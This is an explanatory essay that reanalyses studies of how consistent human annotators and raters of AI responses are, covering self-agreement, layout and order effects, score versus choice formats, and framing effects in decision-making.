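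The people in this experiment disagreed with themselves on 25.8% of labels and with each other on 33.3%. If they had no lasting differences of opinion, the two figures would be the same. Each person's own inconsistency therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the disagreement between two people (25.8 / 33.3), compared with only about two-fifths on the hard kidney pair. So a disagreement over one of these labels is weaker evidence of a lasting difference of opinion than a disagreement over the kidney pair.

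This also explains why the average kappa for self-agreement was only 0.23. Abercrombie and colleagues averaged kappa across items, and on a single item the agreement expected by chance is roughly the agreement between different people:

(0.742 − 0.667) / (1 − 0.667) = 0.23

In other words, a person's own earlier label was only a slightly better guide to their new one than a stranger's label was.

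### From fixed rules to free interpretation

Other studies have repeated labelling tasks that range from applying grammatical rules to interpreting a story.

| Task | People who repeated it | Items repeated | Time between rounds | Agreement with oneself | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing medieval Latin | 1 | 64 word sequences | Weeks or months | Over 99% | Not measured |
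| Sorting news by topic | 1 | 339 texts | Not stated | Alpha 0.80 | Alpha 0.73 |
| Judging uncertain images | 5 | 60 images each | Five months | Correlation 0.79 | Correlation 0.67 |
| Rating how subjective a text is | 2 | 250 texts each | Four months | Correlations 0.58 and 0.42 | Correlation 0.68 in the second round |
| Naming the stages of a myth | 1 | 3 myths | Five weeks to ten months | Kappa 0.17 to 0.29 | Not measured |

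For *Correction as Annotation* (2026), Pizzorno marked the part of speech and grammatical role of every word in about 2,000 Latin sentences from household inventories compiled in Marseille between 1258 and 1446. The inventories are so formulaic that 64 sequences of words came up again in later rounds, which gave him 286 pairs of decisions to compare. He analyzed only two of the sequences differently when they recurred. In one, he treated *lapidis* ("of stone") once as an adjective and once as a noun.

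Pizzorno calls these figures an upper bound, because repeated phrases are the easiest to treat consistently. He was also correcting a program's suggestions, and in later rounds he changed only 14% to 18% of the words. Some of the consistency may therefore come from the program.

Sorting news by topic takes more judgment. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), Kuzman and Ljubešić had a labeller sort articles in four languages into 17 topics. Labellers had little trouble with sport and weather, but they often disagreed about what belonged under "economy, business and finance", which overlaps with technology and the environment. Again, the labeller disagreed with their own earlier labels about three-quarters as much as two people disagreed with each other (0.20 versus 0.27 on the alpha scale).

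OpenAI's GPT-4o was more consistent than the labeller, with an alpha of 0.93 between two runs. But its agreement with the two people (0.69 and 0.75) was about the same as their agreement with each other, so its extra consistency didn't bring it closer to their judgments.

For *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), Sanders, Kriz and colleagues asked people how confident they were, from 0% to 100%, that a still image from an online video came from a particular kind of event, such as a wedding. The images were often unclear, but when people rated them again five months later, their ratings were fairly similar. These labellers had passed a trial that screened out people who misapplied the instructions, so they were probably more careful than most. Even so, by the same arithmetic, the differences between one person's own ratings were about two-thirds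 as large as the differences between people (0.21 / 0.33).

*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports the least consistent labels. One expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments three times each, and each time gave every segment one of seven functions, such as "contact", "disruption" or "return". Kappa was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. The expert had invented the categories, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the difference.

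In two of the myths, the expert went through much the same functions in each reading, and many of the changes came from starting a function a step earlier or later. A line-by-line kappa counts such a shift as a complete change of label, so it understates how similar the readings are.

The five studies fit the idea that people are less consistent when they have fewer rules to follow. But only ten people in them repeated their work, and the studies measure consistency with percentages, alphas and correlations, which can't be compared directly. The myths allow the cleanest comparison, because the same person labelled both the boundaries and the functions of the same texts on the same occasions, but that person was the only reader.

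### Agreeing more with a colleague than with oneself

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts had three people rate 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Two of them rated 250 of the texts again four months later. In the second round, the two agreed more with each other (0.68) than with their own first ratings (0.58 and 0.42).

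The result is weak evidence that the two raters had converged on a shared standard, because the choice of texts can explain most of it. Gailit and colleagues wanted to investigate disagreement, so in 220 of the 250 texts they chose, one person's first rating was more than 50 points from the average of the other two. Some of those ratings must have been flukes, which the raters would be unlikely to repeat. Each rater's self-agreement therefore compares a new rating with an old one that was more likely than usual to be a fluke, while the two raters' agreement with each other in the second round compares two new ratings.

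A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the two raters have identical lasting views and differ only through random error. Across all 1,000 texts, their first ratings had a correlation of r = 0.627, so each rater's correlation with themselves would also be 0.627. Now select texts on which their first ratings were far apart, which lowers the correlation between those ratings to r′. If the ratings are normally distributed, each rater's expected correlation with themselves on the selected texts is

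r × √[(1 + r′) / (1 + r)]

Their expected correlation with each other in the second round is still r. Gailit and colleagues give r′ as 0.148 in a table and 0.237 in the text.

| | Expected from selection alone | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater with themselves | 0.53 to 0.55 | 0.58 and 0.42 |
| The two raters in the second round | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Selection alone therefore makes two people with identical views seem to agree more with each other than with themselves. The calculation is approximate because the real selection involved three raters and the scale has fixed ends.

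A fourth person later rated all 1,000 texts, and her ratings correlated at 0.63 to 0.68 with the first ratings of the other three. On the selected texts, her ratings correlated at only 0.42 and 0.40 with the two raters' second ratings. Those texts therefore seem to be harder than average, which makes the two raters' agreement of 0.68 surprisingly high. They may have shared an idea of subjectivity that the fourth rater didn't. Repeating a random sample of the texts would give a fairer estimate of how consistent the raters were.

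### One screen or two

Labels also depend on how the task is set up. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 Americans to one of five versions of a task in which they labelled tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Every version used the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions, and three people labelled each tweet in each version.

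| Version | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

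The layout changed the share of offensive labels by up to 7.4 percentage points and the share of hate speech labels by up to 6.7. People used each label least often when both appeared on one screen, where they could tick one box and move on. Kern and colleagues suspect this is also the most common layout, because it takes the fewest clicks. When people went through all the tweets twice, once for each label, they used the second label less often than people who started with that label, possibly because of fatigue.

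The experiment followed one from 2022 by Jacob Beck and others, including some of the same researchers. In that experiment, people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. In the later experiment, the difference was in the same direction but less than two percentage points. Using one screen produced the highest number of "offensive" labels in 2022 and the lowest in the later experiment. The two experiments are hard to compare because in 2022 people saw the second question only if they gave a particular answer to the first. Together they show that layout affects labels, but they don't provide a standard way to correct for it.

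Kern and colleagues also compared the majority label for each tweet across the five versions. Alpha was between 0.63 and 0.74 for offensive language and between 0.48 and 0.60 for hate speech. Much of the disagreement may have nothing to do with layout, because different people labelled the tweets in each version. Two groups using the same layout would also have disagreed, and there is no estimate of how much.

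*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), which tests labels produced by language models, deals with this problem by running each version of the task three times. It then compares agreement between repeats of one version with agreement between versions. An experiment with people could do the same by assigning two separate groups to each layout.

### What models learned from each layout

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate copy of BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each version and tested each copy on 750 tweets it had not seen. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with a given label and its accuracy on tweets without it. Balanced accuracy, measured against the combined labels from all five versions, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The one-screen labels produced the worst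 model for offensive language.

The models did not each do best on labels from their own layout, as they should have if each layout had taught its model a different idea of hate speech. They also differed less in how well they ranked tweets from least to most offensive than in balanced accuracy. This suggests that layout mainly changed how bad a tweet had to be before people labelled it, much as people seem to set different thresholds for "forbid" and "allow".

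Comparing the models' predictions makes the effect of the single screen easier to see:

| Average alpha for offensive language | People's majority labels | Models' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| One screen compared with each other version | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| The other four versions compared with each other | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Training on thousands of labels averages out much of the random error, so the models agree with each other more than the groups of people did. But the systematic effect of the single screen remains, and the gap between that version and the others doubles from about 0.08 to 0.16.

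### The items that came before

The items someone has just seen can also change how they label the next one. In one experiment, people labelled a set of moderately hateful tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing milder tweets and 33% of the time after seeing worse ones. This is a contrast effect, the opposite of the anchoring in the judges' sentencing decisions.

In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn tested three datasets to see whether successive labels from the same person were related. They found clear evidence of this, with some labels or scores moving towards the previous one and others moving away from it.

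Other items on the same screen may also affect how people label an image. Sanders and colleagues showed six images at a time, either all from one kind of event, such as weddings, or half from that kind and half from a similar one, such as birthday parties. Labellers' average confidence was at least 95% for 16% of the images in the first version and 19% in the second. Different people saw the two versions, so a difference this small may not come from the neighbouring images.

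One of the Estonian raters described a contrast effect in their own scoring. After several subjective texts in a row, they felt more alert to signs of objectivity and thought they had scored the next texts lower as a result. Gailit and colleagues suggest that this could explain some of the disagreement, since each person saw the texts in a different random order. They also cite *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck et al., 2024), which reported order effects in labels for hate speech and offensive language.

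Showing each person the items in a different random order makes these effects close to random error. If everyone sees the items in the same order, the effects are systematic, and high agreement between labellers can hide them.

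## How consistent are people's ratings of AI responses?

People who rate AI responses usually get little guidance on what makes a response good or harmful, so we might expect their ratings to vary more than labels do. This is hard to check because the same person rarely rates the same response twice. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats and near-repeats in two existing datasets and concluded that many ratings don't reflect a real preference.

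The PRISM dataset contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Participants scored the responses they received from 1 (terrible) to 100 (perfect), using a slider that didn't show them the number. In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be to answer various requests.

### Repeated greetings and reworded requests

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person. They measured similarity using embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that software can calculate how close two texts are in meaning. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

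In 44 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 pairs into four categories:

| Category | Pairs | Average difference | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A noncommittal answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
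| Measurement artifact | 4 | 31.0 | A response that only repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

A measurement artifact is a rating that reflects confusion or inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend handling each category differently. They would discard or downweight non-attitudes, improve how the question is asked when people construct their preferences, and fix the task or screen the raters when there are artifacts. They would use only genuine preferences as they are.

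In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice, but three pairs of prompts seemed to make the same request in different words:

| Request | Average harm rating for each wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
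| **All three** | | **16.7%** |

One person gave the first reactor request 100 and the second 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, who rated two reworded pairs. Two people (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more. The average shift between wordings was 17.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with so few large changes.

### Were they really repeats?

The figure of 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM overstates the inconsistency. Only 65 of those pairs had identical responses. In nearly all the others, the person was scoring different responses to the same prompt, so different scores, such as 80 for a good answer and 60 for a worse one, are not inconsistent.

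The same problem probably affects the claim that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to more than half of their similar pairs. In a robustness check, Ghafouri and colleagues counted 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM, and the two scores differed by 15 points or more in 55% of them. People can't have repeated themselves that often in 8,011 conversations, so most of these pairs are probably different responses to one prompt.

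The 44 exact repeats are better evidence, but they don't show how often scores differ between repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues selected them because their scores differed, and don't report how many exact repeats received similar scores.

Some of the repeated prompts are also so specific that one person is unlikely to have typed them in two separate conversations, such as "You can clearly see he is confused and befuddled". PRISM participants scored more than one response to a prompt, so they may have seen two identical responses together. Someone who wanted to pick one might have scored them differently on purpose.

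Some of the 240 differences in PluriHarms are between requests that people should have rated differently. For example, one request asks what makes children under 12 trust a stranger online, and a similar one asks about teenagers aged 14 to 16. About 106 of the 240 were in the direction that Ghafouri and colleagues expected.

That leaves the three pairs judged equivalent, and even these are debatable. One Goldman Sachs question is about which degrees are common among senior executives, while the other is about where the current chief executive went to college. One app question includes the condition "without exploiting them", and the other includes a request for "detailed steps". A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

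The embeddings were a poor guide to equivalence, since four of the seven prompt pairs above the similarity threshold were not equivalent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.42 between embedding similarity and people's judgments of how similar two AI responses are in meaning. That study used a different embedding model and compared responses rather than prompts, but its result also suggests that high embedding similarity doesn't guarantee equivalence.

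The effect of wording is also uncertain without a measure of how much people's ratings vary when the wording stays the same. The two app questions received almost the same average rating, yet 22.2% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. Because the wording didn't consistently raise or lower ratings, many of these differences may be random error. The average ratings of the reactor questions differed by 15 points, which suggests a systematic effect, although the proportion of people who rated them more than 30 points apart was only slightly higher.

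The four categories are the least well-supported part of the study. The first three have nearly the same average difference, so the scores alone can't distinguish them. Ghafouri and colleagues assigned the categories mainly by content. They classified all 18 pairs involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about them. They present the link between content and category as support for the scheme, but this is partly circular because they used content to assign the categories.

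The "Hello" ratings could have other explanations. A flawless but trivial greeting could deserve 100 because nothing is wrong with it, or 50 because it is nothing special. Someone who switches between these standards is using the scale inconsistently but may have a stable view of the greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently and that a non-attitude can look the same as a very unstable constructed preference.

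### Do consistent raters see more harm?

According to the study, removing inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts on whether the request is harmful. This analysis uses a different measure of inconsistency that doesn't involve repeated or equivalent prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each person and theme with at least five ratings, they calculated

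inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings

A low ratio means that someone rates prompts on the same theme similarly. But those prompts can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and a careful rater's scores should reflect that. A person who gives every privacy question the same score without reading it would have a ratio of zero for that theme.

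People with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than people with above-median ratios. Across all raters, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments. They found no demographic or psychological trait that predicted inconsistency well enough to screen people in advance.

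The link could arise because the scale stops at 100. Dividing by each person's variance is meant to correct for differences in how people use the scale, but it doesn't fully remove the effect of this limit. Suppose there are four dangerous themes and one mild one, with five prompts in each. Rater B considers every prompt 20 points more harmful than Rater A does, but can't give a rating above 100.

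| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings in each dangerous theme | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 |
| Ratings in the mild theme | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 |
| Average rating | 68 | 83 |
| Average inconsistency ratio | 0.31 | 0.20 |

Neither rater makes random errors, and they rank the prompts in the same order except where Rater B's ratings reach the end of the scale. Rater B still appears more consistent.

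This example doesn't prove that the limit explains the whole correlation. The bottom of the scale would also limit some ratings, which would weaken the link. But nine of the 14 prompts in the similar pairs had average ratings above 50, so the top of the scale probably matters more. A better test would compare people's ratings of repeated prompts among raters with similar average scores.

The 18.6% figure is also hard to interpret. For each prompt, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly sampled five raters and took the majority verdict, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. They report that the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they sampled only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they sampled only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% could be 17 out of about 91 prompts, or 17 and 11 combined out of about 150. If there were about 150 prompts, removing the less consistent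 half of the raters changed only about 11% of the verdicts.

Removing a random half of the raters would also have changed some verdicts, because a few people can change the outcome of a close vote. A random half would therefore be the right comparison. The result shows that majority verdicts depend on who is asked, but not that the remaining raters' verdicts are more accurate.

### Replies to objections

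One objection is that statistical models can already handle unreliable raters, for example by estimating each person's error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that their four categories need different treatment, and that the inconsistency leans towards permissive ratings. The first point is stronger, because no error model can recover the opinion of someone who doesn't have one. The lean towards permissive ratings may come partly from how the study measured inconsistency.

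The paper argues that averaging many ratings will not remove all inconsistencies, because some are systematic. The 15-point gap between the reactor questions supports this.

A simpler explanation for the results is that people weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the inconsistencies also appear among people who passed attention checks and depend on the type of content. But someone who passes a check may still not read every response carefully, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves blame inattention for the high scores people gave to responses that only repeated the prompt.

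In reply to concerns about cost, they argue that repeating a small share of the items would be enough to reveal serious problems. They think human ratings will remain important for safety and for adapting models to individual users, even if ratings matter less as developers train models on tasks with checkable answers. They concede that it is still unclear how common the problem is and how much it affects trained models.

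### The same pairs in reverse order

Qiu and colleagues found much higher self-agreement when they deliberately repeated items. Eight people read pairs of AI responses and rated how similar the two were, from 1 to 5. They first rated overall similarity and, a day later, similarity of meaning and of form (such as structure and wording). In each round, each person saw three pairs again, with the two responses swapped, after at least 12 other items.

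| Similarity of | Same rating again | Average change | Agreement between people (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impression | 16 of 24 | 0.33 points | 0.37 |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 0.21 points | 0.33 |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 0.25 points | 0.61 |

No rating changed by more than one point, whereas two different people's ratings differed by more than one point in 16% to 22% of comparisons.

The contrast with PluriHarms is smaller than it looks. Across all three kinds of similarity, 19 of the 72 repeated ratings (26%) changed by one point on the five-point scale. That equals 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, so these ratings would count as inconsistent under the 15-point rule. On the three PluriHarms pairs judged equivalent, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points.

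The main difference is in the large changes. None of the 24 repeats moved by two points or more. If the true rate were 16.7%, the chance of seeing none would be about 1%. If it were 10%, the chance would be about 8%, so the experiment can't show that large changes are very rare.

The task probably explains much of the difference. Whether two responses are similar is a narrower question than whether a response is good or a request is harmful. The raters also had written definitions of all five points on the scale and three worked examples. Swapping the order of two responses should affect similarity ratings less than choices of the better response, because similarity is the same in both directions. People may also have remembered their earlier ratings, since the repeats came within the same session.

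The raters may also have been unusually careful. Qiu and colleagues recruited fluent English speakers from a university community, and these raters gave pairs of identical responses the maximum similarity score 46 times out of 48. Finally, Qiu and colleagues counted all the repeats, while the 44 exact repeats from PRISM include only those with different scores.

### Scores and choices

Developers can ask people to score each response separately or to choose the better of two. The two formats often give different winners, even though they should agree.

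*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared two ways of rating responses from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot. People scored individual responses from 1 to 7, and people also judged the same responses in pairs, choosing one or calling them equal. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the scores implied a different result from the direct choice. Picking at random from the three possible answers would give a mismatch about 67% of the time.

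Much of this mismatch may come from ties in the ratings. If someone gives two good responses a 6 but slightly prefers one when comparing them, that counts as a mismatch. About 80% of the responses scored above 4, which makes ties more likely. Bansal and colleagues also found that people saw the two responses as closer in quality when ratings and comparisons disagreed. Similarly, in the kidney experiments, people changed their choice most often when they judged the patients to be nearly equal.

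The format may also change what people pay attention to. Bansal and colleagues found that people sometimes gave higher scores to responses that contained a lot of information, but preferred the more accurate response when they compared two directly.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, ran a more informative comparison because the same people answered in both formats. They took 720 items, each with two possible responses, from a dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless chatbots. Thirty-three people on a graduate computer science course scored the responses from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose the better of the two or neither. Two people judged each item.

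Their agreement figures can be broken down as follows:

| Comparison | Same preference | No preference in only one answer | Opposite preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, scores and choices | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Two people, both using scores | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Two people, both using choices | 59% | 22% | 19% |

When people changed format, they contradicted their earlier preference outright in 12% of cases, which is not much lower than the rate at which two people using scores contradicted each other. Nobody repeated the task in the same format, so there is no way to tell how much of the 12% comes from the change of format and how much from random error.

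Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that direct choices are easier or more reliable than scores, although developers often prefer them for those reasons. Agreement between people, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for choices once the strength of the preference was included.

Most items that caused strong disagreement in one format did not cause it in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the task than on the item. But with only two people per item, one careless answer can make a clear item look contentious, so random error would also reduce the overlap between formats.

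### Reading and listening

People also prefer different responses depending on whether they read or hear them. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two responses. One group read the two responses one after the other, and another group heard a computer voice read them in the same way. About nine people scored each response in each format.

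The average scores of the two groups favoured the same response for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what a coin toss would produce. To judge how surprising this is, it helps to know how often the groups would agree if the format made no difference. The average scores had a reliability of 0.74 for readers and 0.81 for listeners. If these figures also applied to the difference between two responses, and the differences were normally distributed, the expected agreement would be

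1/2 + arcsin(√(0.74 × 0.81)) / π = 78%

This estimate is probably too high. The reliabilities partly reflect that some prompts received better responses than others, which doesn't help in choosing between two responses to the same prompt. Splitting the readers into two groups and comparing which response each group preferred would give a better noise floor.

Broukhim and colleagues provide separate evidence that the format matters. In their statistical model, listening strengthened the preference for a response on some prompts and weakened or reversed it on others, with no overall shift towards either response. The effect varied between prompts by more than chance would explain.

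Context seems to be part of the reason. For 40 of the prompts, the last message made sense only with the conversation before it. The groups chose different winners for 68% of these, compared with 35% of the prompts that made sense on their own. Both groups read the earlier conversation as text, so listeners had to connect what they had read with what they heard.

When listeners preferred one response, their scores for the two also differed less, by 28 points on average compared with 42 for readers. A more expressive voice closed about 61% of this gap between listeners and readers, which suggests that the flat voice had made the responses sound more alike. In their written comments, listeners more often used the words "user" and "help", while readers more often used "detail" and "response".

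Longer responses received higher scores in both formats, but length affected readers' scores about 40% more. Both groups also favoured the second response, by about 2.6 points. Varying the order balances this effect across a group, though it makes individual raters disagree more.

Written and spoken versions of a response aren't fully equivalent even when the words are identical, because a voice adds tone and pace, and a listener can't skim. The result matters for developers who convert written responses into speech and assume that people's preferences will stay the same.

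### How much people disagree with each other

One person's rating of a response is a poor guide to other people's ratings. In the experiment with readers and listeners, the reliability of a single person's rating was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. By the same formula used for combined survey questions, reaching a reliability of 0.9 for text would take about 28 readers.

Broukhim and colleagues list earlier results for direct choices between two options. Pairs of people agreed on 73% to 77% of comparisons of text summaries, 63% of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and 60% of comparisons of music. If both options are chosen equally often and there are no ties, chance agreement is 50%, so 63% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only 0.26.

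With two or three ratings per response, it is hard to tell whether opinion is widely split or one rater is unusual. For Infinity-Chat, described in *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 labels for each response and each pair of responses. They used 50 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a metaphor about time. People scored individual responses 18,750 times and compared pairs 12,500 times.

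One of their measures of disagreement for a pair is

1 − (votes for the more popular response + half of the ties) / all votes

If 12 people prefer one response, 8 prefer the other and 5 call it a tie, disagreement is 1 − (12 + 5/2)/25 = 0.42. The maximum is 0.5, when the two responses are equally popular or everyone calls it a tie. Jiang and colleagues also looked at how widely the answers were spread over the options. People often disagreed about which response was better, and for some pairs every option was almost equally popular.

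A 13-to-12 split among 25 people could mean that they have firm but opposing preferences, or that they all find the responses equally good and pick one at random. The labels don't show which, because nobody judged the same pair twice.

Agreement among raters doesn't guarantee accuracy. Qiu and colleagues report the Infinity-Chat scores for two explanations of a linear graph, which in mathematics is a set of points joined in a single line. One explanation was correct, and the other gave a definition that contradicted its own example. On a scale from 1 to 5, the 25 raters gave the correct explanation an average of 3.20 and the flawed one 3.92. They also agreed more about the flawed one, with a standard deviation of 0.74 compared with 1.26.

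## Is it a mistake to answer two equivalent wordings differently?

Judges gave shorter sentences when they set them in months rather than years, and raters often favoured a different AI response when they compared two than when they scored each separately. Whether they made a mistake depends on whether both versions of the question deserved the same answer. The usual reason for thinking so is description invariance, the principle that people should rank the same options the same way however they are described.

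In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman treat the principle that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice as essential to any theory of rational choice. They count two descriptions as equivalent if the person would see them that way on reflection, and the choices should match even if the person hasn't reflected. Fisher thinks that attempts to apply the principle have paid too little attention to what people know. For example, a diner who doesn't know that aubergine and eggplant are the same vegetable isn't being irrational in ordering aubergine but refusing eggplant.

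Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, compare framing to looking at two mountains when which one seems taller changes as the traveller moves. At least one impression must be wrong, even if nobody can measure the mountains. The comparison works only if people have true preferences that don't depend on the wording, and much of the dispute is about whether they do.

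### When inconsistency costs money

The clearest mistakes occur when two choices that look sensible separately leave a person worse off together. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to make both of these decisions:

| | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | A: gain $240 (84% chose this) | B: 25% chance to gain $1,000 (16%) |
| Decision 2 | C: lose $750 (13%) | D: 75% chance to lose $1,000 (87%) |

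The most common combination was A and D, which 73% chose. Only 3% chose B and C. But A and D together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, while B and C give the same odds with a win $10 larger and a loss $10 smaller. When another group of 86 people saw the options already combined, all of them chose B and C. In a smaller version with real money, 60% still chose the worse combination.

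Few people would defend choosing A and D after seeing the totals. The disease problem is harder to judge because neither of its programmes is clearly better.

### The disease problem with one wording and with both

The disease problem offers a choice between a programme that saves 200 of 600 people for certain and one that has a one-in-three chance of saving them all. In the 1981 experiment, 72% of students chose the sure programme when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 22% of a separate group chose it when they were described as deaths.

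Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and each additional life makes less difference than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a number of lives is its square root, and that people take the probabilities at face value:

| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | √200 = 14.1 | ⅓ × √600 = 8.2 |
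| Deaths | −√400 = −20.0 | ⅔ × −√600 = −16.3 |

The sure programme has the higher value in the first row and the gamble in the second. The first wording leads people to count lives saved, starting from everyone dying, and the second leads them to count deaths, starting from everyone living. Tversky and Kahneman accept that it isn't obvious which of the two preferences a person should give up.

When people see both versions, far fewer reverse their choice than the results from separate groups imply. In one experiment, McKenzie and colleagues analysed only the 53% of participants who correctly answered a fairly hard comprehension question. Of these, 71% chose the sure programme in the version about lives saved and 55% in the version about deaths, and about 20% chose differently in the two versions.

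Random error probably explains little of this, because it would move about as many people towards the gamble as away from it. If the 20% covers switches in both directions, about 18% moved towards the gamble and 2% away from it.

### Exactly 200 or at least 200?

One defence of these answers is that readers take "200" and "400" as minimums, so the two versions describe different outcomes to them. The psychologist David Mandel, who favours this explanation, ran an experiment that replaced the disease with a war, and asked people afterwards how they had understood the number. He found that 64% had read it as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". The framing effect appeared among people who had read the number as a minimum, but not among those who had read it as exact.

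This is what Mandel's account predicts. However, people reported their interpretation after choosing, so some may have picked the one that justified their choice.

Adding the word "exactly" to the question is a more direct test. Mandel tried this with about 38 people per version, and Simmons and Nelson repeated his experiment with about 98 per version in *Exactly* (2013). They also report results from their colleague Uri Simonsohn, who includes "exactly" when he runs the experiment with his students each year.

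| Experiment | Chose the sure programme: lives saved | Chose the sure programme: deaths | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, original wording | 72% | 22% | 50 points |
| Mandel, original wording | 58% | 26% | 32 points |
| Mandel, with "exactly" | 59% | 43% | 16 points |
| Simonsohn's students, with "exactly" | 63% | 25% | 38 points |

Mandel's sample was so small that his 16-point difference has a margin of error of about 22 points. The true framing effect could be zero or as large as the one he found with the original wording. Simmons and Nelson found a strong effect with "exactly" in a larger sample. The ambiguity of "200" may add to the framing effect, but it can't fully explain it.

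Anton Kühberger raised a related objection in 1995, that the gamble's description covers both the people who live and the people who die, while the sure programme's description mentions only one group. When he added the 400 people who would die to the sure programme's description, answers to the two versions no longer differed. In DeKay's 2026 experiment, however, the effect persisted when the descriptions were matched and complete. McKenzie and colleagues add that similar reversals occur with gambles for money, where people are unlikely to read a sure gain as a minimum.

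### What a speaker's wording reveals

A speaker's choice between two wordings can tell a listener something, even if both describe the same outcome. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, describe an experiment in which people rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with five black sides and one white side, and others had the reverse. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of people with the mostly white die reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of people with the mostly black die.

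A listener who hasn't seen the die can work backwards from this. Suppose black is equally likely to be the rare or the common colour. If the speaker reports three black rolls out of six, the probability that black is the rare colour is

0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36) = 70%

If the speaker instead reports three white rolls out of six, the probability is 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64) = 21%. The two reports are logically equivalent, but a rational listener should draw different conclusions from them.

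Listeners do seem to make such inferences. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full cup of water and an empty one. They asked them to pour water from the full cup into the empty one, then put either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" on a marked square. People asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full. Questionnaires showed that participants hadn't guessed the purpose of the experiment.

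In 2017, Leong and colleagues tested whether these inferences cause framing effects. As McKenzie and colleagues describe the study, one group valued a basketball player more highly after reading that he "made 40% of shots" than after reading that he "missed 60%". A second group read the same descriptions and estimated how well a typical player shoots. Those who read "made" gave lower estimates, which make 40% look better by comparison. A third group read both figures, along with an estimate from someone in the second group. They valued the player more highly when the estimate came from someone who had read "made", although they had never seen a one-sided description.

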